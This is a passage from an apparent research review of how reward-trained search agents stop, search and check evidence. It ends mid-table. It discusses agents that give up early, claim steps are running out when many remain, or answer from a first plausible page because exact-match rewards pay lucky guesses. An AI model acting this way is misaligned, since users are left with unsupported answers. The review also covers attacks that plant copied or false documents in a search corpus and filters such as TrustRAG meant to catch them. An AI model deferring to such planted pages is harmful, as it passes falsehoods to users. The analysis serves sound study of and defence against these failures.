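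Finally, the agent can find the evidence but not use it. Under forced searching with eight copies, Search-R1 reached the primary evidence on 29.5% of all questions but answered only 11.0% correctly, so it still gave a wrong answer in more than three-fifths of the rollouts that contained the right passage. Some of these are ordinary errors, since it answers only about a quarter of the questions correctly even on the clean corpus. But Yang and colleagues note that the forced agents kept siding with the majority of copies after retrieving the true passage, which weakens their claim that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. An agent that finds the true passage on its own may treat it differently from one that finds it only because it was forced to keep searching.

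### Copies taken for independent sources

An agent that finds one true article and several copies of a false claim might side with the copies because it counts them as separate sources. Suppose the agent starts at even odds, and a page is twice as likely to state a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. One page makes the claim 67% likely. Eight independent pages would raise the odds to 256 to 1, or 99.6%. Eight copies of one page should leave the agent at 67%, because the other seven repeat the first whether or not the claim is true.

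Independence in this sense depends on where the evidence originated, not on the number of websites. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) require tracing each source's support for a claim to its ultimate origin, called its evidence root. Two sites that republish the same press release share a root, and a page that summarises what several outlets reported has no root of its own. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) varied the number of roots in a simulation while keeping the number of reports at 16. A method that treated every report as independent did worse than one that tracked the reports' origins, and the gap closed only when all 16 had separate roots.

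Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested research agents for this error in *Evidence Laundering* (EMNLP, 2026). According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. The agents received no further training for the study, so it does not show whether a reward caused the error. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a "provenance gate", a filter that merges pages built on the same template.

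The gate depends on the copies sharing a template. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own paraphrases, which don't share one, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model shown eight copies deferred on 59.4% of questions with the gate and 58.8% without it. Removing near-duplicates didn't help either. TrustRAG, a stronger filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious ones, cut deference to 22.8%, but the model still answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly. On the Flannery question, TrustRAG removed the copies but couldn't search for other evidence, so the agent had no passage about Hearst's start in publishing and abstained.

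Other experiments suggest that models respond to signs of independence that are easy to fake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often language models accept a news claim backed by three copies of one report. Llama 3.2 never accepted the claim when all three copies came from one outlet, but accepted it 71% of the time when they carried the names of three outlets. Another model, phi4, accepted it 21% of the time with a single report, 62% with three copies from one outlet, and 90% with three outlet names. When the prompt included a table tracing every copy to the same wire story, phi4 still accepted the claim 88% of the time.

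*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models strongly discount exact repetitions, which fits the use of paraphrases in both studies of search agents. It also finds that a model is more likely to adopt another source's error if the wrong answer was already plausible to the model, so a planted year for Hearst that is only three years off is more likely to mislead an agent than an absurd one.

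It isn't clear how much of the deference in the EchoSpec audit comes from counting copies as separate sources. The untrained model's deference after reaching the evidence fell from 39.2% with one copy to 30.8% with eight, when it should have risen if the model counted copies as votes. The exact-match agent's deference rose from 27.0% with one copy to 42.5% with three, then fell to 33.7% with eight, a pattern that fits poorly whether or not the agent was counting copies. The extra copies more clearly crowded the true article out of the results.

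### One false document is enough

One false document can be enough to mislead an agent. *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 research tasks and added a single false document to the searchable collection for each. In one task, the agent has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records, which point to Brindle Components. Payment and gate records separately lead to the same answer. The false document is a short trade-magazine review that names another firm, Orison Fabrication.

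This study, published in July 2026, used larger models than the EchoSpec audit and allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use, with five documents per search. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
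| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that did well on the clean tasks lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 because it got few clean tasks right to begin with, and it still switched most of those right answers to the false one.

The tasks deliberately make the false answer easier to find, because one sentence states it, while the true answer requires combining several records. When Nie and colleagues replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63% in a single run. The large drops in accuracy therefore apply to questions whose answers have to be pieced together, and would probably be smaller where a page states the answer outright, as in the Flannery question.

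GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It always retrieved at least one truthful record, but it retrieved a complete set in only 16 of the 100 tasks, down from 45. Without the false document, it answered 81 tasks correctly in the run used for these diagnostics, so at least 36 of those answers came without a complete set of records. The false document made answering this early more likely to produce an error.

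GPT-5.4 could usually do the reasoning. When Nie and colleagues put all the records into its context at once, it solved all 100 tasks, and it still solved 91 when they added the false document. When it did the searching itself, it switched to the false answer on 68 tasks. It solved at least 59 of those 68 when given all the records and the false document together.

Their traces show, however, that stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In one, GPT-5.4 had to find the code name of an archive, searched twice, and gave the false name before it had seen any record that could settle the question. In another, it had to choose a supplier with a valid certificate and three punctual April deliveries. A record showed that the firm named in the false document had delivered at 12:06 when the delivery was due at 11:30. The agent retrieved that record twice but still chose the firm, after nine searches.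 Without the false document, it had solved the same task in five.

Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to "keep searching to confirm rather than stopping at the first plausible answer", accuracy rose from 12% to 28% and deference fell from 84.0% to 69.1%. Two more specific prompts warned that a summary may state an answer directly and told the agent to check it against the underlying records. These raised accuracy to 67% and 64%, but they describe the trap almost exactly, and a user who didn't know what kind of false page to expect couldn't write them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents on credible-looking but misleading material. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the number of false conclusions but didn't eliminate them.

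### A model of stopping too soon

Nie and colleagues use a simple model to show how an agent can be perfect on clean tasks and unreliable once a false claim appears. Suppose the agent has just read the false claim, and refuting it takes $m$ further pieces of evidence. Before looking for each piece, it stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. Otherwise it searches and finds the next piece. If it collects all $m$, it always answers correctly. The chance that it never stops early is $(1-s)^m$, so the chance of a false answer is

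$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 3$, the agent avoids stopping all three times with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so it gives the false answer about 49% of the time. To keep false answers below 10%, its probability of stopping each time could be no more than about 3.5%.

A benchmark without false claims would not reveal the problem. The same agent can score 100% on the clean corpus because, in the model, it stops early only after reading a direct answer, and the clean corpus contains none.

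The search limit doesn't appear in the formula, provided it is large enough for the agent to collect all the evidence. An agent that has already answered can't use its remaining searches. This happened when Yang and colleagues doubled Search-R1's limit.

Real searches often find nothing useful, so the general version lets each search find the next piece with probability $p$. With no limit on searches, the agent then collects all $m$ pieces with probability

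$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^m.$$

If half of the searches succeed, this is about 30% for the same $s$ and $m$, and the agent gives the false answer about 70% of the time. A failed search makes a false answer more likely even when there is no penalty for searching, because it gives the agent another chance to stop. Better queries can therefore reduce false answers even if the agent remains just as ready to stop.

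In these terms, forced searching sets $s$ to zero for the first few searches. Search-R1 still deferred on 55.5% of the questions with eight copies, so much of its remaining deference must come from searches that make no progress or from evidence it found but didn't use. The simple formula leaves out both. In the general theorem, Nie and colleagues allow the agent to give the false answer after seeing a refutation, and they split the total as in the formula for $d$ above.

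They didn't estimate $s$, $p$ or $m$ for any of the models they tested, so the 49% is an illustration, not a prediction for GPT-5.4. *DRNoise* also doesn't isolate the reward as the cause of early stopping, because it compares finished models on two versions of a corpus, not the same model before and after training on an answer-match reward. Nie and colleagues write that their construction doesn't explain why a particular trained model comes to stop this way. An agent could get the same value of $s$ from pretraining, from examples of short searches, or from a prompt that asks for a quick answer.

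## How search counts change during training

Published search counts rise during training in some cases and fall in others. If answer-match rewards taught agents to stop early, the counts should fall. Some researchers worry less about agents stopping early than about over-search, meaning searches that the agent didn't need in order to answer correctly.

Chen and colleagues saw searches per rollout grow throughout training. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent trained on final answers came to search on nearly every question, even those it could answer from memory. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps. *KARL* (Chang, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the software company Databricks trained on two tasks at once. The agent's rollouts became much shorter on one task and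 slightly longer on the other.

| Study | Starting model | Questions | Reward | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | MuSiQue | Token-F1, with 0.1 for correct format | None stated | Searches per rollout rose throughout |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B; Qwen3, 4B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Token-F1 | 5 searches | Rollouts without a search almost vanished by step 50; finished agents averaged 2.2 to 2.9 searches |
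| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Search-R1, 7B, already trained | Four multi-hop test sets | Exact match | None stated | No count before training; 27.7% of search steps judged avoidable |
| Chang and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus | GLM 4.5 Air | Synthetic questions with many clues | Right or wrong | 200 steps | Median length fell from 50 to 20 steps |
| Chang and colleagues, TREC-Biogen | GLM 4.5 Air | Synthetic medical questions that need a report | Share of key facts covered | 50 steps | Median length rose from 4 to 6 steps |

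### Agents that learn to search more

Chen and colleagues trained for two passes through their MuSiQue questions, or about 156 updates. They show the growth in searches as a curve and give no averages. Their 32-billion-parameter models wrote shorter responses over the first 20 updates, then longer ones from about the 60th. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models at first relied on what they already knew, and that the reward then taught them to search instead.

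On MuSiQue, an agent that starts with too few searches can raise its score just by looking up every hop. In one printed rollout, for example, the agent had to name the winner of the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. Its first search returned a different Martín Ramírez. It noticed the mistake, added "political party" to the query, settled on Mexico's Labor Party, and then looked up the Mexican election. The second search corrected the first and the third found the next fact, but neither checked an answer the agent already had.

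When Tang and colleagues trained an agent with an ordinary outcome reward, the share of rollouts with no search fell to nearly zero by step 50. The share of searches the agent made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues treat a search as unnecessary if the model could have answered from memory. But the remembered answer is also the first plausible one, and their agent learned to keep searching instead of stopping at that answer, as the payoff calculation predicts when the reward doesn't penalize searches.

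They also measured three finished agents trained on token-F1 alone. All three searched on every question they could have answered from memory, but only 13% to 16% of their searches were redundant, far below the 50% on the training curve. The two figures may be based on different definitions of redundancy, so the 50% is a poor guide to how many of a finished agent's searches are redundant.

In the same evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 averaged 1.25 searches per question, while Tang and colleagues' agent of the same size averaged 2.94. Both teams trained their agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the training questions alone don't determine how often an agent searches. The reward, the algorithm and the search limit all differed.

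Counts for the same agent can also differ a lot between papers. Tang and colleagues give Search-R1 an average of 1.38 searches on MuSiQue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that it sent exactly as many searches as there were hops on 40.0% of MuSiQue questions and more than that on 51.2%. Every MuSiQue question has at least two hops, so the average must have been at least

$$0.400 \times 2 + 0.512 \times 3 \approx 2.3.$$

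The two teams may have used different versions of the agent or different prompts. A difference of one search between two papers means little unless the same team counted the searches for both.

### What over-search measures count as waste

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Search-R1 needed a search by cutting the rollout off just before the query. They told the agent to answer the current sub-question from its own knowledge and whatever it had read so far. Another model, QwQ-32B, then compared this answer with the one the agent had given after searching. If the two were equivalent, they counted the search as over-search. This happened in 27.7% of search steps for Search-R1 and 20.2% for a second agent, R1-Searcher.

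The comparison tests only whether the two answers agree, so a search that leaves a wrong answer unchanged also counts as over-search. More importantly for the stopping problem, so does every search that confirms a right answer, by definition. Suppose an agent checks 100 answers, 90 of which are right, and the checks correct the other 10. The measure would class 90 of the 100 searches as over-search. But if the agent skipped all its checks, those 10 answers would stay wrong, and it can't know in advance which ones need correcting.

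The same agents also searched too little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found errors in 34.0% of the steps where Search-R1 relied on its own knowledge or reasoning, and in 63% of such steps for R1-Searcher, judged against answers from ChatGPT-4o. Some of these must be reasoning errors that no search would have fixed. But the same agent can search for facts it already knows and guess when it should search, and its average number of searches would not reveal either fault.

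Their remedy, β-GRPO, rewards a right answer only if every token in the agent's search queries had a probability above a threshold β, set at 0.4. A rollout without searches needs only the right answer. The number of searches doesn't affect the reward. They applied β-GRPO to a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and compared it with further training on the usual reward. Over-search was slightly lower with β-GRPO, at 19.9% compared with 21.1%, and the error rate in steps without a search was 34.7% compared with 42.0%.

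SAAS, a method from Tang and colleagues, does penalize searches. For each training question, it samples four rollouts in which the agent can't search and four in which it can. If at least two of the rollouts without search are right, SAAS deducts 0.05 points for each search in a fully correct rollout. If none of them is right but at least one rollout with search is, it deducts 0.05 points for each search beyond the lowest number in any correct rollout. These penalties apply only after accuracy has stopped improving. In an earlier test with a fixed penalty on searches, the agent stopped making searches it needed and training collapsed around step 250.

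Under this rule, one rollout's lucky guess can lower the score of a more careful rollout. If one rollout on the Flannery question guesses 1887 after a single search, a rollout that reads the Hearst article on its third search loses 0.10 points. The results for the 7-billion-parameter agent suggest that the method removed useful searches as well as wasted ones.

| Question set | Searches, answer reward only | Searches, SAAS | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, SAAS | Redundant searches, answer reward only |
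|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.26 | 0.56 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 30.1% |
| HotpotQA | 3.02 | 0.96 | 57.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.86 | 1.18 | 49.2% | 45.9% | 3.7% |
| MuSiQue | 3.63 | 1.30 | 25.3% | 22.6% | 8.1% |

On TriviaQA, the agent made three-quarters fewer searches without losing accuracy. On MuSiQue, Tang and colleagues classed only 8.1% of the original searches as redundant, but SAAS removed 64% of all searches and accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so most of the removed searches can't have been for evidence the agent already had.

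### An agent that began by searching too long

KARL, by contrast, started with a model, GLM 4.5 Air, that often used all 200 steps on a BrowseComp-Plus question without settling on an answer. Each question describes one entity through several clues, and the agent searches a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, receiving 20 results per query.

This setup differs greatly from exact match on encyclopedia questions. The agent wrote its own training questions by exploring the document collections, and Chang and colleagues kept the ones it answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. The reward depended on which required facts the final answer contained. BrowseComp-Plus answers have one required fact, so a rollout is either right or wrong. TREC-Biogen reports have about seven on average and can receive partial credit.

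Chang and colleagues also used a different training algorithm from GRPO. They collected a large batch of rollouts from a fixed version of the model, trained on the batch, and then repeated the process with the improved model. When a rollout's history grew too long, the agent had to summarise it and continue from the summary. The final reward applied to every part of the rollout, including the summaries.

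After the first round of training, the cluster of BrowseComp-Plus rollouts at 200 steps disappeared and the median length fell from 50 to 20 steps. On TREC-Biogen, the median rose from 4 to 6. The agent wrote new questions for each round, which may account for part of either change. But the same model was trained on both tasks together, and its rollouts became shorter on one and longer on the other, which is hard to explain if rewards for final answers simply favour short rollouts.

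One TREC-Biogen example shows why longer rollouts earned more reward there. The question was what can fracture both hands without an injury, and each additional cause in the answer earned part of the reward. In its better attempt, the starting model ran four searches on the usual causes and covered five of the nine required facts. KARL's better attempt used seven searches, including separate ones on seizures and on drugs that weaken bone, and covered all nine.

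### Searches after the evidence was in hand

To see where the BrowseComp-Plus savings came from, Chang and colleagues first examined KARL-BCP, a version of the agent trained only on that task. On synthetic questions that all 16 attempts had solved, the average length of an attempt fell from 51.1 to 36.3 steps. The training data excluded such questions, so the agent had learned to take fewer steps by training on harder ones. Attempts also became shorter on questions that the agent solved sometimes or never.

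They then looked at the main agent on 87 test questions for which the starting model and both trained versions had each retrieved every marked document in both attempts. Because the search results contained everything needed, the remaining differences came from how the agent used them.

| 87 questions, two attempts each | GLM 4.5 Air | KARL, one round | KARL, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 64% | 71% |
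| "Search efficiency" (lower is better) | 91 | 52 | 32 |
| Searches after the last marked document, incorrect attempts | 134.0 | 95.6 | 56.5 |

The figure caption labels the middle row "search efficiency" but doesn't define the term. The chart shows average numbers of searches, so 91, 52 and 32 are probably averages per rollout. They may cover all searches or only those after the last marked document.

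On either reading, most of the fall came from failed attempts, which became less common and ended sooner. At the start, 47% of attempts failed and made 134.0 late searches each, adding about 63 to the average of 91. After two rounds, 29% failed and made 56.5 each, adding about 16 to the average of 32. Attempts that had retrieved every marked document and still got the answer wrong therefore account for about 47 of the 59 searches by which the average fell.

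Chang and colleagues describe searches after full retrieval as wasteful. That description covers a search for a second source as well as a repeat of an old query, and the agent doesn't know which documents the benchmark's makers marked. Unmarked documents can also contain answers. When the trained agents succeeded without retrieving any marked documents, a manual check found that they had used other relevant pages.

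There is good evidence that much of the searching that training removed was repetitive. On BrowseComp-Plus, KARL retrieved 37% more distinct documents than the starting model over the same number of queries. If the agent had only made fewer checks, its remaining searches wouldn't necessarily have become more varied.

Better summaries may have helped too. Chang and colleagues had one model search and another write the summaries, and measured accuracy for all four combinations.

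| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air | Summaries by KARL-BCP |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44% | 54% |
| KARL-BCP | 46% | 57% |

The trained summaries added 10 or 11 points, while the trained searching added 2 or 3. An agent whose summary omits a finding has to search for it again, so some of the starting model's repeated searches may have come from poor summaries. If so, it would be misleading to say that rollouts got shorter because the agent became more ready to stop.

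### Commitments in the traces

Chang and colleagues print several rollouts that show what changed. In one question, the agent had to name the original publisher of a dark graphic novel about a boy's childhood. One of the five clues was that the author was also known by a name matching a *Star Wars* character's.

In its first attempt, the starting model found *The Freddie Stories* by Lynda Barry and its publisher, Sasquatch Books, by its fourth query. It then sent 157 more queries, alternating between the publisher and the missing *Star Wars* link, and reached the limit without answering. It sent the query "Lynda Barry pen name Star Wars character" at least three times, although the collection was fixed and the query could only return the same documents.

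In its second attempt, the model did check a candidate against a clue. It first considered another publisher, Drawn & Quarterly, and ran more than 80 queries trying to confirm that the firm dated from the 1980s. Drawn & Quarterly dates from 1990, which ruled it out, so the model moved on to Sasquatch Books but again ran out of steps before answering.

KARL answered "Sasquatch Books" in both of its attempts, once after 57 steps and once after 7 steps and only four queries. Both times it looked for the *Star Wars* name, failed to find it, and accepted the answer because the other clues fitted. The answer was right. An answer that fits several specific clues is far better supported than the first year an agent reads on a page, but a lucky guess would have earned the same reward.

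Another question asked for the away team's third substitute in a football match, described only through clues about the two clubs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps, and the starting model used all 200 without identifying the player. KARL correctly answered "Sol Campbell" at step 155.

Even this long search didn't verify every clue. The match was Bolton against Arsenal, and one clue was that one of the clubs dated from the 1870s. GLM 4.5 Air's failed attempt had included Bolton's founding date, 1874. KARL's explanation instead seems to apply the clue to Arsenal, and it treats "late 19th century" as close enough. It leaves out the clue about the clubs' combined wins.

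Training didn't eliminate checking. In one trace, KARL had to find how a 2014 review spelled the name of a maid in the novel *Tristana*. It had the answer, "Saturna", by its seventh query, then made 12 more searches. About half looked for the review or the name in it, which could have exposed a mistake. Five searched again for the author's parents and siblings, often in nearly the same words. Counting all the searches made after KARL had the answer wouldn't separate the useful checks from the repetition.

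### Six kinds of rollout

Chang and colleagues sorted two rollouts per model on each of 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions into six classes. A language model extracted features such as when an answer first appeared and which later searches were attempts to verify it. A program then applied the rules below in order and assigned the class from the first that matched. A second model could overrule the result if it was more than 95% confident.

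| Class | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Running Out of Context | The context limit cut the rollout off, or the context was over 85% full while the agent was still searching |
| Exhaustive Search, No Convergence | At least 10 searches, but no answer or only an uncertain one |
| Giving Up Early | Fewer than 8 searches, less than 40% of the context used, and an early or unclear ending |
| Confidently Wrong Early | A wrong answer in the first half of the rollout that the agent held with some confidence and never changed |
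| Explore then Verify | An answer before 70% of the steps, followed by at least two searches to verify it |
| Explore then Commit | A final answer, with at least two different queries in the first third |

GLM 4.5 Air had many more rollouts in the first two classes than KARL. Most of KARL's rollouts, like most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, fell under Explore then Commit. Chang and colleagues describe that class as answering without cross-checking, but the rule also includes rollouts with a single verification search. The order of the classes also matters. An agent that settled on a wrong answer early and then checked it five times would count as Confidently Wrong Early, so Explore then Verify leaves out many failed checks. Human labels agreed with the rules about 75% of the time. The classes are therefore useful for detecting large shifts, such as the drop in endless searching, but not for measuring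 how often an agent cross-checks its answers.

Giving Up Early became more common after training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a spurious link between short rollouts and correct answers. It could easily learn this link if failed attempts tend to run longer, because training would then discourage each decision to keep searching along with the original mistake.

In one of the printed failures, KARL had to identify a cricket match from nine statistical clues. It retrieved the right scorecard, but checking the clues required adding up runs, and KARL kept searching for pages that already contained the totals. During the search it cited "limited steps remaining" with 195 steps left. After 13 searches it concluded that the question might be hypothetical and stopped without an answer. The reward didn't directly favor quitting, since a guess can't score less than no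 answer.

Chang and colleagues present the case as KARL learning to give up, although under their own rules 13 searches without an answer count as Exhaustive Search. The rule for Giving Up Early also doesn't depend on whether the agent answered correctly, so the class may include some quick successes. The increase is a warning sign that fits their explanation, but they didn't run a test that would distinguish a learned preference for short rollouts from other causes, such as weak arithmetic.

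### Why the counts rise in one study and fall in another

How much the starting model already searches explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' larger models seem to have begun by answering from memory, so they had room to search more, while GLM 4.5 Air began with rollouts that often filled 200 steps. A reward for right answers can move a model towards the amount of searching that most often produces them, which means more searching for Chen and colleagues' models and less for GLM 4.5 Air. ASearcher went from fewer than two tool calls to more than 20, while Jayadas and colleagues' small model started at more than six and made about half as many after training on token-F1.

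How search counts change also depends on the task, because extra searches help only if they find something that earns reward. On MuSiQue they can find a missing hop, and on TREC-Biogen another fact for the report. On a BrowseComp-Plus question where the agent has already identified the publisher, a fiftieth search for a *Star Wars* name doesn't raise the score.

Limits on searches or steps can push the counts in either direction. A cap of five searches leaves little room for looping like GLM 4.5 Air's, so an agent that starts low can only drift upwards. A limit of 200 steps allows long loops, but a rollout that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. KARL's training may therefore have contained the same hidden length penalty that Jayadas and colleagues proposed for their token limit. Chang and colleagues found that KARL-BCP's accuracy improved as they raised the limit from 10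 to 200 steps and levelled off between 200 and 400, so the trained agent still benefited from long searches. But they didn't vary the limit during training.

None of these factors determines what happens to corroboration. The figures below are invented, but both patterns are compatible with the published counts.

| Searches per rollout | Agent A, before | Agent A, after | Agent B, before | Agent B, after |
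|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find missing facts | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeats of earlier queries | 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks on a candidate answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 2 | 4 |

Agent A halves its searches but triples its checks, while Agent B doubles its searches and stops checking. KARL looks partly like Agent A because its queries are more varied, although nobody has shown that its useful checks increased. Chen and colleagues' rising search curve could come from an agent like Agent B.

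There is little evidence that training on exact match generally makes agents search less. Yang and colleagues' agent searched more after this training, and the agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained for a full epoch searched almost as much as before. Training on exact match may teach agents to stop at the first plausible answer, but it does not reliably shorten their rollouts.

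## Judging a stopping decision from the evidence in the trace

Two agents can make the same number of searches and reach the same correct answer even though only one of them checked it. In the invented rollouts below, both agents search a collection without planted pages to answer the Flannery question.

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| First search | "William Flannery architect employer publishing" returns an unsourced page saying that Flannery worked for Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887 | The same query returns the same page |
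| Second search | The same query returns the same page | "William Randolph Hearst newspaper career" returns a biography that gives 1887 |
| Third search | The same words in a different order return the same page | "Architects who worked for William Randolph Hearst" returns a history of Hearst's houses that names Flannery |
| Answer | 1887 | 1887 |

Both rollouts score 1 on exact match, and both used three searches. Agent A had its answer after the first search and never tested it. Agent B ran two searches that could each have exposed a mistake, one in the year and the other in the link between Flannery and Hearst. If the first page had given the year as 1890, A would have answered 1890 after the same three searches, while B would have found 1887 in the biography. Telling the two apart requires reading the trace, which records what the agent searched for, what came back and when it answered.

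### What search counts mix together

Question difficulty distorts search counts because hard questions lead to both more searches and more wrong answers. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' rollouts, failed attempts averaged 48.7 searches and successful ones 22.1. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search tools. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. In failed rollouts, agents often kept searching long after they had stopped finding anything new.

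The share of relevant documents an agent had retrieved was a much better guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99, though with only six agents that figure is just descriptive. Part of the gap in turns arose because GLM 5.1 often sent several queries at once. On average, gpt-oss-120b took 3.0 times as many turns as GLM 5.1 but ran only 1.6 times as many queries.

In some tasks, systems that take more actions tend to score higher. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark that asks for well-sourced reports on practical questions, found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the number of actions and the score across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 actions and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 and scored 37.1%. A report can earn credit for each additional fact it covers, so searching longer can raise the score more than it would on a question with one short answer. But the count includes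 actions other than searches, and the systems differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that extra searching caused the higher scores.

Copied sources inflate any count of pages read, since the eight planted pages about Hearst amount to a single source.

Cut-off rollouts make an agent hard to judge, whether one includes them or leaves them out. Tongyi DeepResearch, another of the agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues tested, answered 52.2% of the questions correctly. It gave no answer in 38.0% of its rollouts, mostly because it had filled its context window. When it did answer, it was right 84% of the time. Leaving out the unanswered rollouts would therefore make the agent look very reliable, but treating them as wrong answers would make it look careless.

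The diagnosis also depends on whether failures without an answer are counted. Liu, Mao and colleagues separate failures in which the agent never retrieved a document that settles the question from those in which it retrieved one and still failed. Tongyi DeepResearch never retrieved such a document in 56.9% of all its failures, but in 39.0% of the failures in which it gave an answer.

Comparing only completed rollouts can make a fall in search counts look like a rise. Suppose that before training, half of an agent's rollouts answer after 3 searches and the other half reach a limit of 10 without answering. After training, the first half are unchanged and the other half answer after 8. The average over all rollouts falls from 6.5 searches to 5.5, but the average over completed rollouts rises from 3 to 5.5 because it now includes the longer rollouts.

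### A short search may confirm a memory

An agent may also search briefly because it remembers the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much recent models could answer with no tools. MiniMax M2.5 did best on BrowseComp, a set of questions that OpenAI designed to require long searches. It answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts, so its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%.

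An agent that remembers an answer can look it up, find a page that agrees, and stop. The rollout is short, but it contains a check, because the page could have disagreed. An agent that knows nothing, reads the same page and copies its answer has made the same single search and checked nothing. (The first agent's check may still be weaker than it looks, since the model may have learned the answer from that very page.)

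To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models they tested scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp.

Agents finished many BrowseComp questions within very few turns, but did so much less often on the new questions, where most rollouts were longer. The new questions weren't much harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions in similar amounts of time. The agents were the same on both sets, so the longer searches didn't come from training that made them more careful. Conversely, a newer model may need fewer turns on a fixed benchmark because it remembers more of the answers.

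*LiveBrowseComp* also traced where queries came from, counting a query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in the search results. More than half of all queries were model-originated, and the share grew as rollouts went on. It reached 70% to 80% late in a search, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

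A query that starts from the model's own guess can be a useful check, as long as the agent gives up the guess when the evidence goes against it. It is more worrying that the agents rarely used the evidence they found. After an agent retrieved a document that supported the right answer, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

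### Why removing the evidence did more harm than removing the tools

In another test, the researchers removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the agents search the rest. The remaining pages were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. All six models did worse than they had with no tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's from 44.5% to 8.0%.

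Without tools, a model can only give the answer it remembers. If it searches and finds no support for that answer, it may switch to another candidate suggested by misleading pages or keep searching until it runs out of context. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that a robust agent would have discounted the uninformative results and kept its plausible answer.

That conclusion is too hard on the agents. In an intact collection, a failure to find support is evidence against an answer. Suppose a remembered answer is 60% likely to be right, and a search would find support for it 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

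$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14.$$

An ideal reasoner would now consider other answers. In the altered collection, the search finds nothing whether the answer is right or wrong, so the probability should stay at 60%. But the agent cannot know that somebody removed the documents.

For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict the theorem that a search that carries no penalty never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score. The theorem assumes that the reasoner knows how likely each search result is if its answer is right and if it is wrong. Some of the low scores may also come from agents that refused to submit an answer they couldn't support, which is what a user who wants corroboration would ask of them. The test shows that agents often abandon a remembered answer when a search fails to confirm it, but it can't show how much of that is bad reasoning.

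### How often agents answer without good evidence

Shao and colleagues built SeekBench to judge whether an agent had the evidence it needed when it answered. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. After each search, a language model labels the results on two points. They are clear if they are unambiguous and concern one subject, and sufficient if they seem to contain what the agent was looking for. The evidence state is the number of these labels that apply:

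$$E = \text{clear} + \text{sufficient}.$$

Evidence is good if $E = 2$, partial if $E = 1$ and poor if $E = 0$. Search results for Arthur Lee that included both the musician and the politician would be unclear, even if they contained the place the agent needed.

Shao and colleagues applied this to 28,493 traces from seven question sets. They compared Qwen2.5-7B before search training, the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt ("few-shot"), and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling. On a smaller set that people had also labelled, its agreement with the human labels was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

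| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
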